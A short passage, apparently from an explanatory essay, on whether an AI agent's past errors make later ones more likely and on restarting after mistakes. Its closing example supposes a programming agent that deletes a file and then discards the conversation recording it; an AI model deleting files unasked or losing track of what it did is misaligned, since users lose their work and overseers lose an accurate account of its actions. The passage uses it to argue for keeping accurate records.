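Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about reasoning models suggests that training can remove at least one form of the problem. But where past errors do make future ones more likely, the two questions about the doctor are harder to separate. An agent that has just made an error should choose the best course still open, but it also has a new reason to doubt that it will follow it through.

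Starting again helps only if the new attempt begins with an accurate record of what has already happened. If a programming agent deletes a file and then discards the conversation in which it did so, the file will still be missing, so the record for its next attempt must include the deletion.
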